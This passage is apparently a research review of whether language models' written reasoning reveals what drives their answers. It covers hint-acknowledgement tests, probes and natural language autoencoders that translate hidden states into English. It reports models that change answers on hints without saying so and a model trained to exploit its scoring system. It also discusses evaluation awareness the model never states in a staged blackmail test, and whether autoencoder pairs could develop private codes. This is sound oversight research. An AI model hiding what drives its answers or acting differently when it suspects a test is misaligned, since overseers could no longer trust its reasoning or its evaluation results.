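Answer onset is the first token at which a program can extract the answer from the text. Commitment is the earliest point before onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88) and after which it never favours another answer. The lead is the number of tokens from commitment to answer onset. Measuring it uses no hidden-state probe, so the lead compares the answer implied by the model's probabilities with the answer stated in its text.

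In the main task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in a five-line template to decide whether the sum of four numbers is even. The average lead was 17 to 20 tokens in three versions of this task and 31 tokens in a task that compares two sums. In a stricter replication with cleaner templates, the average leads were only 3.5 to 4.7 tokens for the three versions and 13.7 for the comparison.

The template may explain part of the lead. A person can infer the verdict from its fourth line, which states whether the sum is even or odd, but the program that defines onset doesn't register the verdict until the fifth line gives it. A lead of four tokens therefore need not mean that anything was hidden from a reader. Commitment is also visible only in hindsight. A simple rule that stopped as soon as δ had passed the threshold and kept its sign for three steps picked the eventual answer about 52% of the time in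 the parity tasks, barely above chance. Steering along directions that predict δ changed it by an average of 0.115, compared with a typical margin of 2.58, and did not flip any of the model's written answers.

### A decision that appears at the end

Mendi and Bent (2026) report a very different result in *Why2Speak*, where Qwen3-8B followed a conversation between several people and decided whether to speak up, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. They trained linear probes to predict the decision from the model's hidden states before the reasoning, at three points within it and at its end. For comparison, a classifier trained only on the words of the conversation reached an AUC of 0.631.

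Before the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.664. It stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at the quarter, halfway and three-quarter points, statistically indistinguishable from the text baseline, and then rose to 0.976 at the end. A probe can detect an early decision in this task when there is one. After Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the model to decide without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt had an AUC of 0.997.

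That comparison makes the probe reading taken before the reasoning fairly convincing. The three readings taken within the reasoning are weaker evidence, because each uses the hidden state of one token at an arbitrary point in the text. Boppana and colleagues found that such probes missed answers that an attention probe could detect. The test also had only 196 cases, built from short excerpts. On full conversations, though, the probe did find a modest early signal beyond the text baseline.

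The jump to 0.976 also needs careful interpretation. By the end of the reasoning, the model has usually written something close to its conclusion, and its attention blocks have carried information from that text into the last hidden state. A probe on that state may only be detecting a sentence such as "I should stay silent". The 0.631 baseline used only the conversation, so a fair comparison would need a baseline that also uses the reasoning.

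Mendi and Bent saw signs of this problem when they probed for the kind of contribution the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. At the end of the reasoning, the probes agreed more with the kind the model had named in its text than with the true one. This pattern was mostly absent when they probed before the reasoning. The same caution applies to any probe used part-way through a chain of reasoning. The reader in *Reasoning Theater* helps by showing how much of the answer the text had already revealed.

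### Whether the written steps affect the answer

Forcing an early answer can itself change how the model operates. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke up on 98.9% of the occasions when it should have stayed silent. Cutting its reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the format. Mendi and Bent found that keeping the real first half still pulled decisions back towards the original ones, so the content of the reasoning also had a modest effect.

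*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a more detailed test. It plants an error in one step, deletes the steps after it and measures how much the model's preference for the right answer drops. The drop was largest for errors planted 70–85% of the way through the chain, and later steps contributed little or even worked against the right answer. On one set of logic problems, Gemma-2-9B was right 99% of the time, yet corrupting its reasoning made it prefer the right answer more strongly. The same model solved none of the bracket puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning, although a probe recovered the depth of the brackets from its hidden states with 82% accuracy. Written steps can thus be unnecessary for a right answer, and they can fail to use information the model has computed.

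### Hints the reasoning never mentions

Written reasoning can omit the cause of an answer as well as the answer itself. An experimenter who plants the cause knows what the reasoning should mention. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by someone else, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations did not mention it.

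Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each question with and without a hint, kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and counted how often the reasoning mentioned the hint. Young reports rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

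Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%, and it had little to do with their size. A second method first searched for telltale words and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models:

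| Hint | Sonnet's judgement | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on the judge, and also on the hints, so it is not a fixed property of the model. For the professor hint, almost every chain mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half as treating the opinion as a reason for the answer. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

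Some switches may also have happened by chance, in which case the reasoning had nothing to acknowledge. Moving the wrong answer to the first position, with no added text, was followed by only 186 switches. A similar number of accidental switches would be a small share of the 3,232 cases of unauthorised access, but more than a quarter of the 650 cases in which the hint was a supposed earlier answer, the type with the lowest rate.

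More is lost between the reasoning and the final reply that users read. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a keyword count shows only that the replies omit the hint, and short replies omit most of what the reasoning contains, whether or not it is relevant.

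### Omission and false explanation

A chain of thought that never mentions a hint may still accurately describe some of the steps that led to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since any short text has to leave out most of a model's computation. In their experiments with three small models, the test classed at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. Replacing these chains with an ellipsis changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in up to 60% in one, so these chains affected the answer even though they left out the hint. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the hint's effect passes through the written text, they also found that a chain can carry part of that effect without mentioning the hint.

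When Zaman and Srivastava sampled 16 chains per question, Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor in at least one chain on nearly 90% of questions. This standard is lenient, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach the same figure, and a user normally sees one chain. The result does show that the model can put this influence into words, so most of these omissions are not due to an inability to express it. For hints in metadata or in visual marks, extra attempts made almost no difference, which is harder to explain by brevity.

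Calling an explanation false is a stronger claim than calling it incomplete, because it means the text gives a reason that is untrue or had no effect on the answer. The sentence about Messi is a false explanation because its premise is untrue and appeared only under steering. In Young's experiment, the hinted answer is wrong, so a chain of thought that argues for it without relying on the hint must usually contain a mistake. The mention rate does not show whether that mistake produced the answer or was added to support it. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the stated reason and see whether the answer changes.

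The mention rate is also only one of the two measurements needed for a codification loss. The target is whether the hint influenced the answer, since a reader with the prompt can already see the hint itself. The mention rate measures what the text reveals about that influence. Measuring what the hidden states reveal about it requires a probe trained to detect the influence, or a method that describes hidden states in English.

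## Translating hidden states into English and back

A probe can show whether a hint influenced an answer only if someone first suspects the hint and collects labelled examples. An English description of the hidden state could also include things nobody had thought to look for.

Earlier systems of this kind needed labels. In LatentQA, researchers trained a language model to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them, using prompts for which they already knew the answers. *Activation Oracles* (2026) tested such models far outside their training tasks and found that they could recover facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that did not appear in the input text. But this training works only for questions with known answers, and nobody has a full list of what a hidden state contains.

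*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the labels with a round trip from hidden state to English and back. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state into English, and a second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the hidden state from the English alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text carried enough information to rebuild it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, developed the method and has used it to look for things its models leave unstated, such as awareness of being tested. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026).

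### One round trip

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. They saved the model's hidden state at the line break from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. They then rescaled this vector to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its size.

The verbalizer starts as a complete copy of the model under study. Its prompt is an instruction to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The software replaces the placeholder's usual embedding with the saved hidden state, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer has no access to the couplet. It writes its description one token at a time, up to about 500 tokens. For the line break, the description mentioned a humorous poem about an animal and possible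 endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit".

The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that supplied the hidden state. It reads the description inside a short fixed prompt. The software takes the reconstructor's own hidden state at the last token, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant vector. The result, ĥ, is an estimate of the original hidden state h. The loss is the average squared distance between the two over many hidden states and descriptions:

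L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

When both vectors have length 1, the squared distance depends only on the angle θ between them:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2(1 − cos θ).

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training reward is the negative of this quantity. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles to the original and −4 for one pointing the opposite way.

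### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

An untrained copy of the model produces nonsense when given a hidden state from a late layer in place of a word, because it has never received such an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began training with a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the hidden states at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the summaries. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with bold headings, persisted through the rest of training.

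In the second stage, the two models learn from the verbalizer's own descriptions. The reconstructor uses ordinary regression, because a small change in its weights moves ĥ slightly closer to h or further away. The verbalizer chooses between separate words, so it uses reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of each hidden state, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Suppose two descriptions produce vectors whose cosines with the original are 0.93 and 0.90. Their rewards are −0.14 and −0.20, so the update makes the first description more probable relative to the second.

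Nothing in this reward requires readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the second safeguard, a penalty on departing from the writing style of the warm start. It compares the verbalizer's current probability for each next token, p, with the probability p₀ that it assigned after the warm start:

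penalty = β Σ p log(p / p₀).

The sum is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and grows as the verbalizer gives higher probability to previously unlikely tokens. The constant β sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses a β of 0.01.

### The fraction of variance explained

A squared distance is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers compare it with the error of a system that ignores its input and always returns the average hidden state, h̄. The fraction of variance explained is

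FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Suppose there are only two hidden states, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.8, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.36 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first and (0.96, −0.28) for the second, each squared error is

0.16² + 0.32² = 0.128,

and the FVE is 1 − 0.128/0.36, or about 0.64.

The warm start typically gave Fraser-Taliente and colleagues an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, their NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the training steps raised FVE by about the same amount, so progress slowed as training continued. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), working outside Anthropic, reran the recipe on three open models in *Understanding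 Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and reached about 0.75.

These scores need a baseline, just as a probe's accuracy does. For the model Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that read the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, so much of the variance can be predicted from the most recent words. An NLA with access to the hidden states at 12 consecutive positions reached about 0.8.

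FVE fits into the framework of usable information if the target is the hidden state itself. The state determines itself completely, so 1 − FVE is the share of its variance that a particular verbalizer and reconstructor lose. A better pair might lose less. The earlier experiments measured a different loss, because the model under study wrote the message itself. An NLA's description shows how much of a hidden state a specially trained model can put into a few hundred words, and the original model may put much less of it into its answer.

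### Variance and facts

An FVE of 0.7 means that a description captures 70% of the variance in the hidden states, not 70% of the facts or bits in them. Suppose the topic and style of a text account for 90% of the variance in a set of hidden states, and the truth of its main statement accounts for 1%. A description can leave out whether the statement is true and still have an FVE of 0.99. If it includes only that, its FVE is 0.01, even though that is the information that matters.

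In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found that changing a decisive word in a description can have little effect on how accurately the hidden state is reconstructed from it. One edit, for example, changed only "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a user who wanted help with trademark compliance. Over a set of conversations, edits that made one claim false increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true hidden state by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructions were already 22 degrees off, so the squared error rises by about half a percent for the false claim and 17% for the paraphrase.

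Chalnev's experiments show the same problem from the other side. His descriptions of hidden states from Qwen3-8B led to reconstructions with a cosine of about 0.8. They were specific enough that, in a pool of 1,000 hidden states, the reconstruction was closest to the right one 95.7% of the time. Yet a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token did better on every yes/no question than GPT-5 did from the description:

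| Question about the text | Probe on hidden state | GPT-5 reading description | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% | 0.10 bits |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% | 0.14 bits |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% | 0.26 bits |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% | 0.28 bits |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% | 0.33 bits |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% | 0.95 bits |

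The last column assumes that the two answers are equally common and that each observer's confidence matches its accuracy. On those assumptions, the same method of description loses a tenth of a bit about one target and nearly the whole bit about another. Some of the difference arises because the probes were trained on labelled data. The verbalizer failed on language largely because it was trained only on English text, and adding other languages to its training raised the score to 78.5%.

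The contrast was even clearer in arithmetic. After a prompt such as "4 * 7 = ", a probe read the first digit of two-digit answers perfectly, but only 52% of the descriptions contained that digit, and none of the 50 contained the exact answer. The descriptions mostly gave common numbers such as 5, 10 or 12, so some of the digits probably matched by chance.

Comparisons between models also show that FVE is a poor guide to content. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for the two Haiku models, but it scored best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information known to be relevant. Differences between the underlying models make this comparison hard to interpret. Within each model, scores improved as FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions.

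A description can supply useful information without reducing squared error. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely hidden states that point up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, which provides one bit of Shannon information. But left and right average to zero, as all four states do, so the reconstructor's best guess is still zero and its expected squared error stays at 2.

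FVE also covers only one layer and one token position. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers. Descriptions from an NLA just below the middle layer mentioned this scoring system. Descriptions from NLAs two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned specific biases of the model but not the scoring system behind them. A high FVE at the later layer could not have shown that the scoring system was missing from the descriptions.

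### Tests for a private code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code in which, for example, the order of the snippets carries information that no human reader would notice. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, all of which should preserve the ordinary meaning. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences, or removing contradictory claims, lowered FVE much more, but these changes also removed information that the reconstructor could legitimately use.

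Denamganaï ran an independent test on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that was not involved in the NLA's training rewrote 60 descriptions while preserving their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction 2.1% as far as replacing the description with one from a different conversation did. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, which is unsurprising because word order affects meaning. About 5% of the rewrites moved it more than a quarter as far. The rewriting model came from the same family as the verbalizer, so the two may share patterns of wording that a human reader lacks.

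These results are good evidence against a code that relies on exact wording, but a code could also rely on which claims the verbalizer makes. If the verbalizer mentioned a particular king whenever a text concerned Korean history, the reconstructor could use the king's name as a sign of the topic, whether or not the text mentioned him. Paraphrasing and translation would keep the name, so neither test would detect this code.

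The verbalizer could also gain reward by copying the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw descriptions quote sentences from the text, but quoting did not dominate. Copying was more common when Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer hidden states from 12 consecutive positions. The longest sequence shared by a description and the text then averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard design.

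### False claims about the input

Many claims in the descriptions are false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from the carrot couplet, where a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", though the prompt contained nothing like it.

Lek and colleagues measured how often this happens in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A separate language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into individual claims and checked them against the text that preceded the hidden state:

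| Model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct continuation chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

For the last column, the same judge had to identify the true continuation of the text using only the description. It nearly always succeeded, so a description can be useful for prediction even if most of its claims are unsupported. An unsupported claim is not necessarily wrong, because the text may not contain enough information to settle it.

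The errors tend to be in the details. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly states that the last clause gives someone's real name, but offers three invented names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern for Opus 4.6, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. The text supported the descriptions' claims about its theme more often than their claims about named people or exact quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

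Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found two signs that a claim is true. True claims recurred more often in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The second sign is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims, which suggests that the reconstructor gets some information from false but related claims. For this reason, they read the descriptions for repeated themes and look for separate evidence before relying on any specific claim.

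It is less clear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as their NLAs trained. But in Lek and colleagues' three reruns, the share of unsupported claims rose, and an index combining unsupported claims and writing defects correlated closely with FVE (0.78 to 0.96). The two groups used different models and judges, which could explain the disagreement. Both found that writing quality declined.

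### Changing a planned rhyme

Checking claims against the input cannot show whether a description is right about something the model has not yet written. At the end of the first line about the carrot, the description suggested that Opus 4.6 was already preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

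Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original).

They then added this direction to the real hidden state at the line break,

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push, and let the model write the second line. Without the edit, the line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

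The experiment shows that editing the English description can produce a vector that changes the model's behaviour as expected. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate. The vector came from text containing the word "mouse", so it may have made that word more likely without altering any plan. A more direct test is to replace the hidden state with the reconstruction from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The plan in Opus 4.6 may therefore be mainly in another layer, or spread over several positions.

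A second edit did not name the desired output. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions at the end of the formula and added the resulting direction to the hidden state there. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the direction may act like an extra instruction in the prompt, so the result does not show that the model had a belief about its reward.

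### More layers, more positions and rewards for true claims

Later work addresses several of these weaknesses. Bazzani and Mossing began with a standard NLA for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and found that some information was easier to recover from other layers. They used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. For six of the words, the verbalizer's descriptions revealed the secret more reliably when it received a hidden state from an earlier layer, even though it had been trained only on layer 24.

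They therefore gave the verbalizer 28 vectors at once, one from each of layers 8 to 35, while the reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24. The NLA became better at recovering both the six secret words and concepts that the experimenters had injected at layer 12, and it did about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a learned weighted average of the layer-24 hidden states at all earlier positions as another input mainly helped with estimating when a book was written.

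Averaging over positions can also reduce the number of descriptions needed, because each one then covers a whole stretch of text. Whether this loses information depends on how widely the information is spread. The secret word was easiest to recover at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over longer stretches diluted it. In another test, a tool failed and the model invented the missing result. Signs of the invention were present throughout the false passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the window extended beyond that passage.

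To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 checked each description against the preceding text and four possible continuations, and scored it from 1 to 9. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a list of musical genres, the standard NLA described an "indie music blog", while the one trained with the reward produced "Music listing involving release or artist context", which is unlikely to be false but gives little information. Adding the reward only for the last 50 iterations, after 500 without it, made the claims substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The only clear drawback was that the NLA detected injected concepts less often.

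Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Their Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state together with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. The word "horizontal" now helps, because it can rule out an upward direction that the noisy copy leaves open. Compared with their ordinary reruns, the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. Accuracy on classification questions changed by less than one percentage point. Predictions of whether the model would answer or refuse improved for Gemma but became somewhat worse for Qwen and Apertus.

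### When longer training removes useful content

Bazzani and Mossing tracked their test scores over 500 iterations of reinforcement learning, averaging over 12 runs. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, the recovery of secret words and injected concepts kept improving for most of the training, but two other scores fell while the reconstruction reward was still rising. One was for the historical period of a book. The other was for mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had to answer without writing out its working, where the judge looked for a plausible method in the description, such as Vieta's formula.

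A likely explanation is that different details compete for space in the descriptions, which were limited to 150 tokens. A phrase about the solution method may help reconstruct the vector less than more detail about the prompt's wording, so details about the wording can displace the method as training continues. FVE then rises, but so does the codification loss about the method, and a researcher who chose the NLA with the highest FVE could end up with less useful descriptions.

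A third group of scores stayed flat after the first 100 iterations. One measured whether a judge could tell from the description if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, information that a chain of thought often omits. Bazzani and Mossing marked an incorrect option with a symbol that had indicated the right answer in 30 earlier questions, then removed the mark to see whether the model's answer changed. The new recipes did not raise this score either. One possible reason is that the hidden state at the mark contains little information about what the model would have answered without it, in which case no description of that state could explain the hint's effect.

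## Whether the descriptions report the hidden state or guess from the input

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can write a correct description by adding facts from its own training that are not in the hidden state. Suppose a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and the description mentions France. The model under study may have inferred the country and stored it in the hidden state, or the state may represent only the Eiffel Tower and the verbalizer may have added France. Either way, a researcher could have inferred France from the prompt and would learn nothing new from the description.

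The formula for codification loss handles this by treating the prompt as background. The matching control for descriptions is an input-only baseline.

### Answering without the hidden states

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applies this control to two methods older than NLAs. In one, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA's data answers questions about another model's hidden states. The other, Patchscopes, can work without training. It copies a single hidden state into a model that is processing a question and records what the model writes next.

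The task came from earlier studies of these methods. The target model (the one under study) processed a text about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer had to supply a related fact, such as the currency. Other questions covered a dish's country of origin, an athlete's sport or position, a product's maker and a star's constellation. For the baseline, an ordinary copy of the same model received the original text and the question.

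| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Input-only baseline | 64% | 68% |

With Llama, the trained verbalizer scored seven or eight points higher than the baseline on the questions about athletes but 13 points lower on the one about dishes, so it had no overall advantage. High scores on this task therefore cannot show that a verbalizer extracted anything from the hidden states beyond what the text gave. The verbalizer did use the hidden states, since they were its only source of information about the text.

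In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the target's hidden states, then gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama, which also averaged 64%. This suggests that a verbalizer could do well on this task by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge, without reporting anything the target had worked out.

The same warning applies to some tests of NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score well on all five tests they used to track their NLAs' progress. They used those tests to compare NLAs with one another, and that comparison doesn't require the descriptions to score higher than a model that reads the input.

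### Whose knowledge a description contains

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts that the verbalizer lacked. They invented people, gave each one a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music, and fine-tuned the target on these people's biographies.

In one version, each person's attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with their name. The verbalizer trained on LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time, but an ordinary model that had never learned about these people got 36% right from the input text. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on the result, the verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. When the researchers made up both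 the names and the attributes, neither method got any answers right.

The researchers also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer on made-up facts and giving it hidden states from a target that had not been trained on them. Averaged over the six attributes, the LatentQA method was right 27% of the time and Patchscopes 37%. When both models had been trained on the facts, the figures were 24% and 35%, so accuracy did not depend on whether the target had been trained on them.

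These averages are weaker evidence against verbalization than they seem. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, and Patchscopes gets credit if any of several outputs contains the answer, so luck may account for much of both scores. A linear probe on the target's hidden states averaged only about 25%, which suggests that the states contained little about these attributes in a readable form. A verbalizer can't report facts that never entered the state, but this one still answered with guesses that suited the name, which is worrying.

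An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so the two usually store the same facts. If the verbalizer adds a fact to a description, the model under study probably has that fact in its own parameters too. This makes such additions less serious but also harder to detect.

One of Anthropic's audits illustrates both points. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in the system that scored it, and the model had learned about those errors from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked automated investigators, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. Investigators with an NLA could find it without searching the training data, but a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help those who had one.

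The verbalizer in this audit started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned from the invented documents and could have supplied the study from memory. But the NLAs for a later layer had presumably learned the same material, and their descriptions did not mention the scoring system, which is evidence against pure recitation. Where the verbalizer got the study may not matter to an investigator, since the fact was in the model's parameters either way, but it does matter for claims about what the model represented when it wrote a particular answer.

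Another audit concerned early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In one case, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. A reader of the English prompt would have had little reason to expect Russian, so this is good evidence that the descriptions conveyed something from the hidden states.

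### Unstated awareness of being tested

Developers test a model's safety in staged situations, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers usually find out only if the model writes that it suspects a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

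Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the hidden state at each one. They flagged the transcript if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of these descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them. A separate grader checked whether the responses themselves mentioned a test.

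The researchers compared 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts from real use. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as a rough noise level and set a threshold of 5%, which 10 of the 16 evaluations exceeded. In seven of those ten, none of the responses mentioned a test. The blackmail test was the only evaluation in which more than 5% of responses did.

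The 5% line is not very reliable. With 2 flags in 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The flagging rule is also sensitive to rare errors. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would contain at least one such error. A flag rate only slightly above 5% in an evaluation is therefore weak evidence by itself.

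The researchers made a steering vector by subtracting the model's hidden states on a control prompt from its states on a matching prompt that announced a test. Adding a small multiple of this vector at every layer while the model worked on six evaluations raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six, and subtracting it lowered the share. The effect appeared even on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, where the responses never mentioned a test. The researchers also examined transcripts from an earlier audit that had subtracted the vector at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations. Six of those evaluations had shown almost no awareness before steering. On the other three, both the flags and the stated awareness declined steadily as the strength increased.

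Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests. For example, a chemistry question from GPQA became a message from someone who had just scanned a compound and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise.

The comparison with real use and the realism edits both change the text, so a verbalizer that only recovered the format of a question could produce the same pattern. Some flagged descriptions seem to do this, referring to a "GPQA-style question" or to the format of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Steering is better evidence because the prompt stays the same, but it inserts a test-related vector into the hidden states, so it doesn't show that the model forms one on its own.

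Šekrst and Geld object that a hidden state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to all three manipulations the same way. On their reading, the experiments show that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not that this state is a belief about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make no claim about the strength of any such belief. A flag rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested, and they recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

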